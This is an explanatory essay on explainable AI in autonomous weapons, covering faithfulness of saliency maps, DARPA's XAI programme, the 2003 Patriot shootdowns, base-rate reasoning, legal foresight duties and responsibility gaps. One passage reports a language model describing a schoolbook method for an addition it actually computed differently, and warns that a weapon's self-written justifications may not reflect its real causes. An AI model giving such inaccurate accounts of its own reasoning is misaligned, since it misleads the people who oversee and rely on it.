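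A live display is of little help to a supervisor if it shows only a probability. Puscas asks what an operator should make of an "87 per cent" chance that an object is a legitimate target, or of the other 13 per cent.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. People tend to judge explanations by whether they make sense, but an unfaithful explanation can also make sense.

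Julius Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, which destroyed what the models had learned, and then made the heat maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Others produced maps that looked much the same as before, because they were largely tracing edges in the photograph. These methods could draw much the same outline of a tank for a trained model and for one that had learned nothing, so a crisp outline doesn't prove that a model has recognised the tank.

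Surrogate models can mislead in a different way. Marijan describes how researchers fit a simple, readable model, such as a short decision tree, to the outputs of an opaque one. Suppose the tree agrees with the munition's model on 95 of every 100 images. It may reach those answers for different reasons, and it misdescribes the model's behaviour on the other five, which could include the digger. Marijan cites scholars who say such methods offer an "ersatz understanding". LIME also relies on a simple approximation, and Puscas notes that it has sometimes been unreliable. Because LIME hides patches at random, two runs on the same photograph can produce different lists.

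Testers can check whether a heat map is faithful by hiding the patches it highlights. If those patches matter, hiding them should lower the score more than hiding the same number of patches at random. The test is imperfect because a photograph with many patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

Explanations can nevertheless expose a bad model. The classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies comes from the paper that introduced LIME, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. They built in the flaw to see whether people would find it. Of 27 students with training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The result is encouraging, but people could recognise this flaw at a glance. A heat map is less useful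 if the model relies on a texture that people have no name for.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the American military's research agency, made the largest early attempt to turn such methods into something soldiers could use. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, write that the agency conceived the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its goal was to help end users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. According to XAITK, a software toolkit that grew out of the programme, university and industry teams developed explainable models and interfaces, studied the psychology of explanation, and evaluated the results on problems in data analytics and autonomy.

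Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that a user might ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" These call for different kinds of knowledge. A heat map may help answer the first, but a single explanation can't show when a system fails. Finding that out takes many trials in varied conditions, and a user could learn it without any explanation of individual outputs.

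The programme produced many techniques but no universal solution, because different users needed different explanations. In its experiments, people preferred systems that explained their outputs to those that gave only outputs. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the mental effort of reading an explanation could worsen it. Puscas likewise warns that some explanation tools could add to an operator's workload in intense combat.

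### Explanation methods since 2025

More recent research has tried to trace the steps inside a model instead of inferring them from its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked a text-generating model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal pattern that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible picture, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too. But they obtained a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

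The same work shows why a model's explanation of its own output needs checking. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying the one. An army might fit a munition with a model that writes a justification for every target. These justifications would be easy to read but might have little to do with what caused the strike.

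The munition's recogniser is far smaller than a language model, which may make its workings easier to trace. But tracing how it processed one image does not show how it will process the next, and a commander will seldom have a specialist available to interpret the trace.

According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), technical fixes will probably solve only part of the problem of opacity, and an opaque target-recognition system authorised to attack could cause mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces should shift their attention from the reliability of models to how well people and machines work together.

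Wood thinks explanations are most useful to designers and troubleshooters, and the evidence on faithfulness supports this. Developers have time to compare several methods, alter the model and check whether a supposed cause is real. If a heat map shows that the munition's model relies on ploughed furrows, they can collect new images and retrain the model before the army sends the munition to the plains.

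## What commanders, operators and testers each need to know

What people need to understand about a weapon depends on what they have the power to decide. A commander who learns that the munition's model relies on ploughed furrows can't retrain the model, but can keep the munition away from stony ground or choose another weapon.

### Levels of understanding

At the shallowest level, an operator can work the controls well enough to enter the search area, launch the munition and order it to break off. Functional understanding comes next. Some people also know how the munition's failures arise. If they know that it mistakes a digger with a folded arm for a tank, they can recognise a danger that no manual lists, such as a row of diggers parked for the night. Mechanistic understanding is the deepest level.

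| Role | Main decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to activate the weapon, let it continue or stop it | What each control does in each mode, and the signs of a known failure |
| Commander | Whether to use the weapon in this attack | What it will do in this place at this time, and what commonly makes it fail |
| Tester | Which conditions to try, and what the results support | How failures arise, and enough about the mechanism to guess where to look for them |
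| Legal reviewer | Whether the state may use the weapon, and within what limits | What it does across all its expected uses, and how good the evidence is |
| Developer | What to build or change | How the mechanism works, and how crews will really use it |

A developer may know every layer of the model but have little idea how a tired crew will handle the munition at night. This gap matters early in development. Ding's *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety at the concept stage, when no operator has yet used the system.

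Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the user's ability to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it goes wrong. If jamming cuts the munition's radio link, the operator can no longer correct it, so control depends entirely on what the commander predicted before launch.

### One recogniser in two places

Suppose testers find that a recogniser detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. The share of flagged vehicles that are military depends on the mix of military and civilian traffic, so it may not be close to 95 per cent.

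Take an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. On average, the recogniser will flag 9.5 of the military vehicles. It will also flag 2 per cent of the 990 civilian ones, or 19.8. Only 9.5 of its 29.3 hits, about 32 per cent, are military. In an area where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, it will flag 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 98 per cent of its hits are military. If *p* is the military share of all the vehicles, then:

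share of hits that are military = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

When 21 of every thousand vehicles are military, about half of the hits are civilian. For nine hits in ten to be military, about 159 of every thousand vehicles must be military. The recogniser and its accuracy are the same in both cases, so a commander who knows the accuracy but not the surroundings can't tell what share of the weapon's hits will be civilian.

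A quicker way to do the sum is to multiply the starting odds that a vehicle is military by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, when there is a hit. This requires both the tester, who can supply the 47.5, and an intelligence officer, who can supply the starting odds, which are 10 to 990 in the first area.

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate may also change, because it is an average across different kinds of civilian vehicle. Suppose that nine-tenths of the civilian vehicles in the tests were cars and lorries, which the recogniser never flagged, and the rest were diggers, of which it flagged 20 per cent. Near a quarry where half of the civilian vehicles are diggers, the recogniser will flag 10 per cent of civilian traffic. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles there are military, that makes 99 false hits and 9.5 correct ones, so about 9 per cent of the hits are military.

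In a real army, different people would hold these facts. The developer knows that diggers confuse the recogniser, and the intelligence officer knows about the quarry. Each passes on what seems relevant, but neither has a reason to mention or stress their own fact without knowing the other's. As a result, nobody draws the conclusion, even though the army has all the facts it needs.

Every army has to divide knowledge among specialists, but in doing so it loses sight of how the facts combine. Someone, probably the commander or a staff adviser, has to know enough about each specialty to ask the right questions.

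### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, worked on early studies which suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats. In its first guidance, the Army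 told crews not to use it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to control each engagement by hand. Hawley writes that the Army left the war with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He described the dangers in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observe that rule-based systems often do well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. Patriot had no learned model, but it had much the same problem as a munition trained over farmland and then sent to the plains.

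The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The British board of inquiry thought the classification criteria were much too broad (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending jet could meet them.

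A reply from the Tornado's identification equipment would have prevented the mistake. The battery's crew sent an electronic query and received no answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They knew the software had classified the aircraft as a missile, the query had gone unanswered and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They lacked a wide picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and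 included little on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two inquiries are compatible because the crew could follow their instructions correctly and still not know that a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder might look like a missile as it came in to land.

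After this, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The system fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

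Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and that the Patriot missile fired at it switched on its own seeker on arrival and found the F/A-18. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says instead that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret. The difference matters for fixing the system, because better classification criteria might help with a mislabelled aircraft but would do less about interference that makes the radar report an object where there is none.

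Neither crew needed to know how the radar processed its signals. The Tornado crew needed to know how false alarms arise. The tactical director needed the more basic knowledge of what an order would do in the current mode. The commanders' safeguard had made this harder to remember by turning a routine preparation into the decision to fire.

### Two views of the remedy

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of those engagements as clear successes and the ninth as a probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so real targets were an even smaller share than in the vehicle example. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on fewer than one in 20,000 of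 those sorties, but the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its eleven engagements.

The board identified three shortfalls:

- The electronic identification system performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
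- Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

For the last of these, the board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Hawley supports better oversight but doubts that people can do what it requires. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert when nothing happens, and a supervisor who has not been following events needs time to understand them before stepping in. Hawley thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for supervisors would be.

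He sets three conditions for prudent use. Users must accept that the system can make mistakes and learn from experience when to rely on it. Crews need real expertise, which they gain by practising on difficult cases. Developers must stop fixing every requirement at the start. By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. But courses were not much longer, operators still changed jobs before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

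Hawley's argument is more convincing on this point, because a crew with more authority but no better reason to doubt the display would probably still have fired on the Tornado. However, he is judging an Army that had ignored his warnings for a decade. The board's other two recommendations, to repair the identification system and share the air picture, would also have helped, even with a poorly trained crew.

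### What public sources show about other weapons

To find out whether Patriot's problems are typical, Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. They used public material such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry factsheets, press reports and existing databases. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much a person can contribute. They then studied shootdowns involving four systems: Aegis, Patriot, the Buk that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor-M1 that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

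Several close-in weapon systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have turned operators from controllers into supervisors who formally keep a veto but often lack the time or knowledge to use it. They argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to. In their view, operators have meaningful control over a strike only if they have a functional understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and are able to question the machine's choices.

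Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue is only indicative. Many capabilities are secret, manufacturers may overstate or understate them, and failed tests are seldom made public. The word "autonomous" is also unreliable. The British inquiry applied it to the battery that shot down the Tornado, meaning that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. Rules of engagement are mostly secret too, so outsiders may not know that a navy rarely uses the automatic mode a brochure advertises. In the Tehran case, it is unclear which mode the crew was using. Iranian officials claimed that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have confused them.

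They also chose cases in which something had gone wrong. These cases show how supervision fails, and they are strong evidence that a human veto can be ineffective. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because an operator who correctly stops an engagement prevents the event that would have led to a public inquiry.

Bode and Watts applied a similar method to loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), which combines a catalogue of 24 munitions with evidence from recent wars, including those in Libya and Ukraine. They found growing uncertainty about how people control individual strikes, and were concerned about the munitions' use against people and in populated areas. Citing the study, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* reports that some of the munitions use AI, generally computer vision, to help recognise targets.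 It adds that operators usually approve the strikes, although the munitions appear to have the potential to attack without approval.

Public sources seldom show whether an operator approved a particular strike. A video of a munition diving at a tank looks the same either way, and the difference may be only a software setting. Outsiders also cannot easily learn what the operator knew about the munition's weaknesses. Most of the evidence about what Patriot operators knew came from official inquiries and a psychologist who worked for the Army.

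### Interfaces, training and time

A good interface can give operators some of the understanding that the Patriot crews lacked. If the tactical director's display had warned that any launcher made ready would fire immediately, the director might have given a different order. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have hesitated if their screen had shown how loosely the track fitted the criteria, or had reminded them that a missing reply can mean a broken transponder.

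Designers often fall well short of this. Hawley recalls in *Machine Failing* that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money. Drones have crashed because the buttons for different settings looked too similar.

In the UNIDIR study of interfaces, Puscas treats usability and training together, because even a well-designed display gives operators effective control only if they know how to use it. An interface can also show only what the weapon senses and what people have entered. The munition's display might mark an object as a doubtful match, but it can't warn of a quarry that nobody has put on the map.

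Training can fill part of that gap. According to Hawley, Patriot crews before 2003 qualified through rote drills, which left them as poor as the software at handling unusual events. Crews learn more from hard cases, such as a friendly aircraft that sends no reply or a missile track that is only interference. Instructors could show the munition's operators images it got wrong and ask them what the images have in common. But someone has to find those failures first, and simulators are worst at reproducing the extreme situations in which a crew's skill matters most. Ding cites work by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use. A crew that has learned a system on the test range may therefore have to relearn parts of it in war.

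How much of this knowledge a crew can use depends on how much time they have. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute, which is long by the standards of air defence and might have been enough to wait for the track to change. A supervisor of a close-in gun has perhaps six seconds before the first shot. That is enough to recognise a pattern learned in advance, but not to consult a manual, call another ship or read an explanation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that at the speed of ship self-defence, keeping a person in the loop can work less well than leaving the person out. If so, the gun crew's understanding matters most beforehand, when they are deciding whether to switch on automatic mode and checking which friendly aircraft are due back.

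The munition's operator may have a little longer. If the munition starts its dive 600 metres from a vehicle and flies at 40 metres a second, it will strike after 15 seconds. In that time, the video has to reach the operator, the operator has to notice that the vehicle is a digger and send the order to break off, and the order has to reach the munition. With fifty munitions in the air, several might dive at once. If the enemy is jamming the link, the operator can't call off the strike, and only what the commander knew before the launch can still protect the digger's driver.

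## Whether using a weapon responsibly requires knowing how it works

The munition's commander must decide before launch whether its strikes over the stony plains will be lawful. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a responsible decision requires knowing how the recognition model arrives at its scores. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. An attacker must judge beforehand what effects an attack is likely to have.
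2. That judgement needs good grounds.
3. A test record alone is not good grounds if the weapon will operate in conditions unlike those of the tests.
4. The attacker therefore needs some knowledge of how the weapon reaches its outputs.

### Judging effects in advance

Treaty law firmly supports the first step. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021), a legal study of opaque AI in weapons, points out that the proportionality rule depends on foresight, because it refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" and to the advantage "anticipated". The law doesn't penalise attackers who acted rationally and in good faith but had bad luck or made a reasonable mistake, and a good outcome doesn't excuse a reckless attack. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. This presumably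 applies even if the weapon happens to strike only tanks.

Wood argues that it matters whether people can predict what an autonomous weapon will do if it meets a given thing, even if they can't predict what it will meet. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who send it can't know what it will find inside, so they can't know what it will do. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. Intelligence officers can estimate what is on the plains, but the commander also needs to know what the munition would do on meeting each of those things.

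### What counts as good grounds

The law requires attackers to consider all relevant factors, including the weapon's characteristics and any conditions that could affect its accuracy, but it does not require certainty. Kwik and van Engers note that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and that an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

Good grounds for relying on a weapon can be purely statistical. A gunner can't say why one shell lands forty metres too far and the next twenty metres short, but trials have shown how widely the shells scatter. Conversely, a weapon can have a familiar mechanism and still be unlawful. In 2007 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket system as indiscriminate because it was too inaccurate for its users to direct at specific targets in Zagreb.

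In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, begins a list of ten questions by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He then restates the question in terms of proportionality, but asks about a process whose outcome nobody can predict, which is a different question. If nobody can predict the effects of an attack, nobody can judge whether they will be excessive, so such a process almost certainly can't count as proportionate. The first question remains open, because the crew of the ship's gun can predict what it will fire at without being able to explain its radar software.

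The ICRC also treats explanation and prediction as one requirement. It argues that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if the weapon's design prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. That comparison fits a weapon nobody can predict, but not a gun whose crew can predict its output without being able to explain it. It therefore supports a need for explanation only where prediction depends on it.

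### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how the system produced them. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same process may later produce disastrous ones.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to make this worry precise. In their example, a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee when Federer is close to winning. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that Federer is the champion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because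 the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Nozick called the missing connection "tracking". For the munition's model to track tanks, two conditions must hold across a wide range of settings:

- If the object were a tank, the model would classify it as one.
- If the object were not a tank, the model would not classify it as one.

Suppose the model responds to furrows rather than tanks, and most of the tanks in the test images stood in ploughed fields. It may score very well in the tests and still fail both conditions, since it would miss a tank on bare stone and might attack a tractor in a furrowed field. Tracking also depends on what would happen in cases the testers didn't try, which the test record doesn't cover.

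The third step of the argument applies only when conditions change, but this includes the ship's gun, because conditions at sea always change a little from day to day. The gun's crew can ignore most of these changes because they know that the gun responds to speed and course, which don't depend on the colour of the sky. Knowing roughly what the gun responds to therefore makes even its long record easier to rely on.

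### Whether the conclusion follows

The fourth step goes slightly too far, because an attacker could collect new evidence instead. The army might fly the munition over the plains for a month without a warhead and compare its choices with those of human observers. If it picked out the armoured vehicles and ignored the diggers, the commander would have a record of its performance in the right conditions, even though nobody had learned how the model works.

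The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the attacker needs either evidence from similar conditions or knowledge of what the weapon's outputs depend on. In war, the army may not have time for a month of trials, and the enemy may control the airspace. The army must then find out what the model responds to, or not use the munition there.

This knowledge need not go very deep. The ICRC compares it with knowing how a guided bomb finds its target. A commander who knows that a bomb follows a laser can expect smoke to interfere with it, and one who knows that it uses satellite navigation can expect false signals to do so, without knowing how to build either guidance system. The ICRC wants users of an autonomous weapon to understand its sensors, target profile, possible errors and reactions to deception. This is mostly functional understanding, with enough about the mechanism to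 predict what might disrupt the weapon.

Commanders don't need to discover all this themselves. Kwik and van Engers think it unrealistic to expect them to trace an algorithm's steps when lives are at stake, especially as commanders couldn't meaningfully alter the algorithm in the field. A commander needs a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. Developers and testers should do the deeper investigation earlier and pass on what they find as warnings and limits on use. Kwik and van Engers cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a case where too little effort had gone into finding the system's weaknesses during its design, so its operators didn't know about them.

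Boothby likewise holds that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the legal review and the instructions for use. This works well if the munition's instructions forbid its use over stony ground. If they don't mention the ground, the commander can follow them and still have no good reason to expect the munition to work there.

### When opacity breaks the law

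Although no rule of international humanitarian law mentions opaque software, Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity can lead to a breach by interfering with people's duties before, during and after an attack. A reviewer may be unable to establish that the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A commander may be unable to foresee how enemy countermeasures or the number of people nearby will affect it. After an unlawful strike, the armed forces must try to prevent another, but they may be unable to find the cause, particularly if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. If they can't correct the fault, they have to withdraw the weapon from use.

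Kwik and van Engers conclude that these duties are difficult or impossible to fulfil with a fully opaque weapon, so a state arguably could not use one lawfully. This conclusion covers only fully opaque weapons, and opacity comes in degrees. The munition's model is not fully opaque, because developers can run it on altered images and see how the scores change. A system made of several models can be harder to understand than any of its parts.

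They also acknowledge that opaque models may perform better, and that better performance could save lives. Suppose that in tests an opaque model wrongly attacks one in every 100 civilian vehicles it sees, and a more readable model attacks three. The readable model's error rate will stay the same in the new theatre, but there is a probability *p* that the opaque model's rate will rise to ten in 100. Its expected number of wrongful attacks per 100 civilian vehicles is then:

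1 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 1 + 9*p*

This is more than three if *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Choosing the model with the better test score is therefore sensible only if the army has reason to think *p* is low. The less people know about what the opaque model responds to, the harder *p* is to estimate.

Boothby adds that a ban on all unexplained processes would forbid capabilities that technology is about to produce and that states fighting for survival can be expected to pursue vigorously. This is a reason to doubt that states would obey the ban, but it doesn't show that attacks using these capabilities would be lawful.

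### Wood's case against a general demand

Wood gives several arguments that soldiers need to predict what their weapons will do, not explain why. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and some opaque AI is used for tasks where it is unlikely to pick the wrong target. Wood's example is programs that learned to fly fighter jets in simulated close combat. It may be impossible to say why such a program banked left, but it is unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy jet. The example is fair for dogfights, but it doesn't extend to air combat in general, as the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns show.

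Explanations can't help anyone during an unsupervised attack. Wood argues that they would also help little beforehand, because they would have to list everything that might influence the weapon's behaviour, such as viewing angles, temperatures and light. The full list would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit a factor that turned out to matter.

Explanations may even do harm. Wood cites a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program produced two heat maps for a picture of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The maps looked remarkably similar, but a supervisor who saw only the first might have found it reassuring. Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box", so that armies give explainable weapons to people who barely know them, or assume that training on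 one system prepares a crew for another.

Wood would rather rely on experience. A dog's handler predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never met it, even if the psychologist knows more about what drives dogs. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, including one that means food is near. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food would still need to know how fast he normally sniffs. Wood therefore wants soldiers to train alongside an AI system from early in its development and become handlers who can recognise when it is likely to misbehave.

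This is a serious challenge to the fourth step, because familiarity can be good grounds for a prediction even when no one can explain the behaviour. But familiarity is also a kind of record, and it may mislead in conditions the record doesn't cover. A handler who has worked with a dog only in quiet villages may misjudge it under artillery fire, and a crew that has flown the munition only over farmland may misjudge it on the plains. Each munition is also destroyed when it strikes, so no crew can get to know one over years of service. Crews could get to know the model that all the copies share by watching its choices on thousands of images and unarmed flights, but only if the army gives them the time and doesn't keep changing the model.

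Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, train their systems in as many situations as they can, and set them to avoid false targets even if that means missing real ones. The less an army does this, the less its crews can rely on familiarity.

Wood's main example of failed teamwork is the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Wood blames poor cooperation between people, machines and units, not a lack of understanding of the Aegis system's processes. Ding's account makes this less certain. If the computer had given the airliner's old track number to another aircraft, a crew member who knew it could do so might have questioned the readings. In that case, knowing this one fact about how the system worked could have helped more than general familiarity with it.

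### Soldiers, dogs and copies

Commanders can't inspect a soldier's brain, yet they send soldiers to find and attack the enemy. If this is responsible, it may seem unfair to demand a better understanding of how a machine works.

One reply is that soldiers recognise the same reasons we do. A soldier sent to destroy tanks understands why a digger is not a target, even if nobody has mentioned diggers. The soldier may mistake a digger for a tank in bad light, but so might the commander, who can therefore anticipate the mistake. The commander is much less likely to anticipate that a model will attack a tractor because of the furrows around it.

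People can also question a soldier before and after a mission. Boothby, who isn't writing about Wood, makes the related point that people can identify, understand, forgive and learn from human errors, whereas they may be unable to find out what went wrong with an AI, or to find out in time. Soldiers forget, lie and make up reasons afterwards, which weakens this contrast, but a commander can at least ask a soldier how they understood an order and correct a misunderstanding before anyone fires.

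Scharre's point that copies of a weapon share their errors holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose an army sends out fifty soldiers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, one will, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in 20 million. Now suppose the army launches fifty munitions that use the same model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in the model makes every copy attack the wrong target. The average is again one wrongful attack, but there is a 2 per cent chance of fifty. Kwik and van Engers think it is especially urgent to find the cause of an error when an army has many identical systems in the field.

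Copies also have an advantage, because once developers have found and corrected the flaw, they can update all the munitions, whereas an army has to train each soldier separately. It is more valuable for someone to know what the model responds to when both a flaw and its correction can affect every copy.

These replies are weaker against the comparison with dogs. A dog doesn't understand the laws of war, and nobody can ask it why it bit someone. But an assault dog works with a handler who knows that particular animal, and one dog's bad habit can't spread to fifty others overnight. As for simpler tools, Wood quotes the US Marines' creed about mastering one's rifle, which a marine can do without studying metallurgy. But a rifle doesn't select targets, so its user has far fewer kinds of error to anticipate.

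Wood's case refutes the rule that every user must be able to explain every output, but it doesn't show that an army may send the munition to the plains when nobody, from the developers to the commander, knows what its model responds to.

### Who is to blame

Whether an attacker took enough care is a separate question from who deserves blame if the weapon kills the wrong people, because the weapon may do so even after a careful launch and may harm nobody after a careless one.

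In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it and knew the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. When a machine goes on learning after delivery, the manufacturer can no longer specify what it will do and the operator can't predict it. Matthias concluded that neither can justly be blamed, and he called this a responsibility gap.

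The munition's model is frozen, so it doesn't create the gap in quite this way. Its developers can at least say what conditions they tested it in. If the manual covers only farmland and the army uses the munition on stony plains, Matthias's reasoning suggests the army has taken on the responsibility.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines a more advanced machine that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and because a truly autonomous machine makes choices they could neither predict nor control. The commander didn't control those choices either, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow compares the commander to someone who sends child soldiers into battle. The children make their own decisions but are not fully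 responsible for them. Sparrow concludes that using such machines would be unethical, because the people killed in war and their families are owed someone who can answer for each death.

Sparrow concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. The munition has no aims of its own, so it is much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's machine. But the comparison holds only if the munition's commander also knows roughly what the risk is. Gunners know how widely their shells scatter, whereas the commander may have no idea how often the model mistakes diggers for tanks on the plains.

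That ignorance can make punishment difficult. Kwik and van Engers point out that the International Criminal Court generally requires a defendant to have known that the crime "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Even a looser standard requires awareness of a risk. They draw a comparison with the American case against Michael Coscia, a trader whose software manipulated the market with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for this function. If he had asked only for profit and the software had learned to place false orders by itself, the prosecution might well have failed. Opacity could similarly protect commanders and designers by keeping them ignorant.

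### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent such gaps by saying what must be true before anything goes wrong. They begin with a drunk driver who causes an accident. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to act responsibly, but the blame traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. They extend this idea to systems that involve many people. Under their tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must:

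- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the munition's programmers know that it confuses diggers with tanks, but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but, because of poor training, thinks the munition hardly ever makes mistakes. Nobody meets both requirements, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap.

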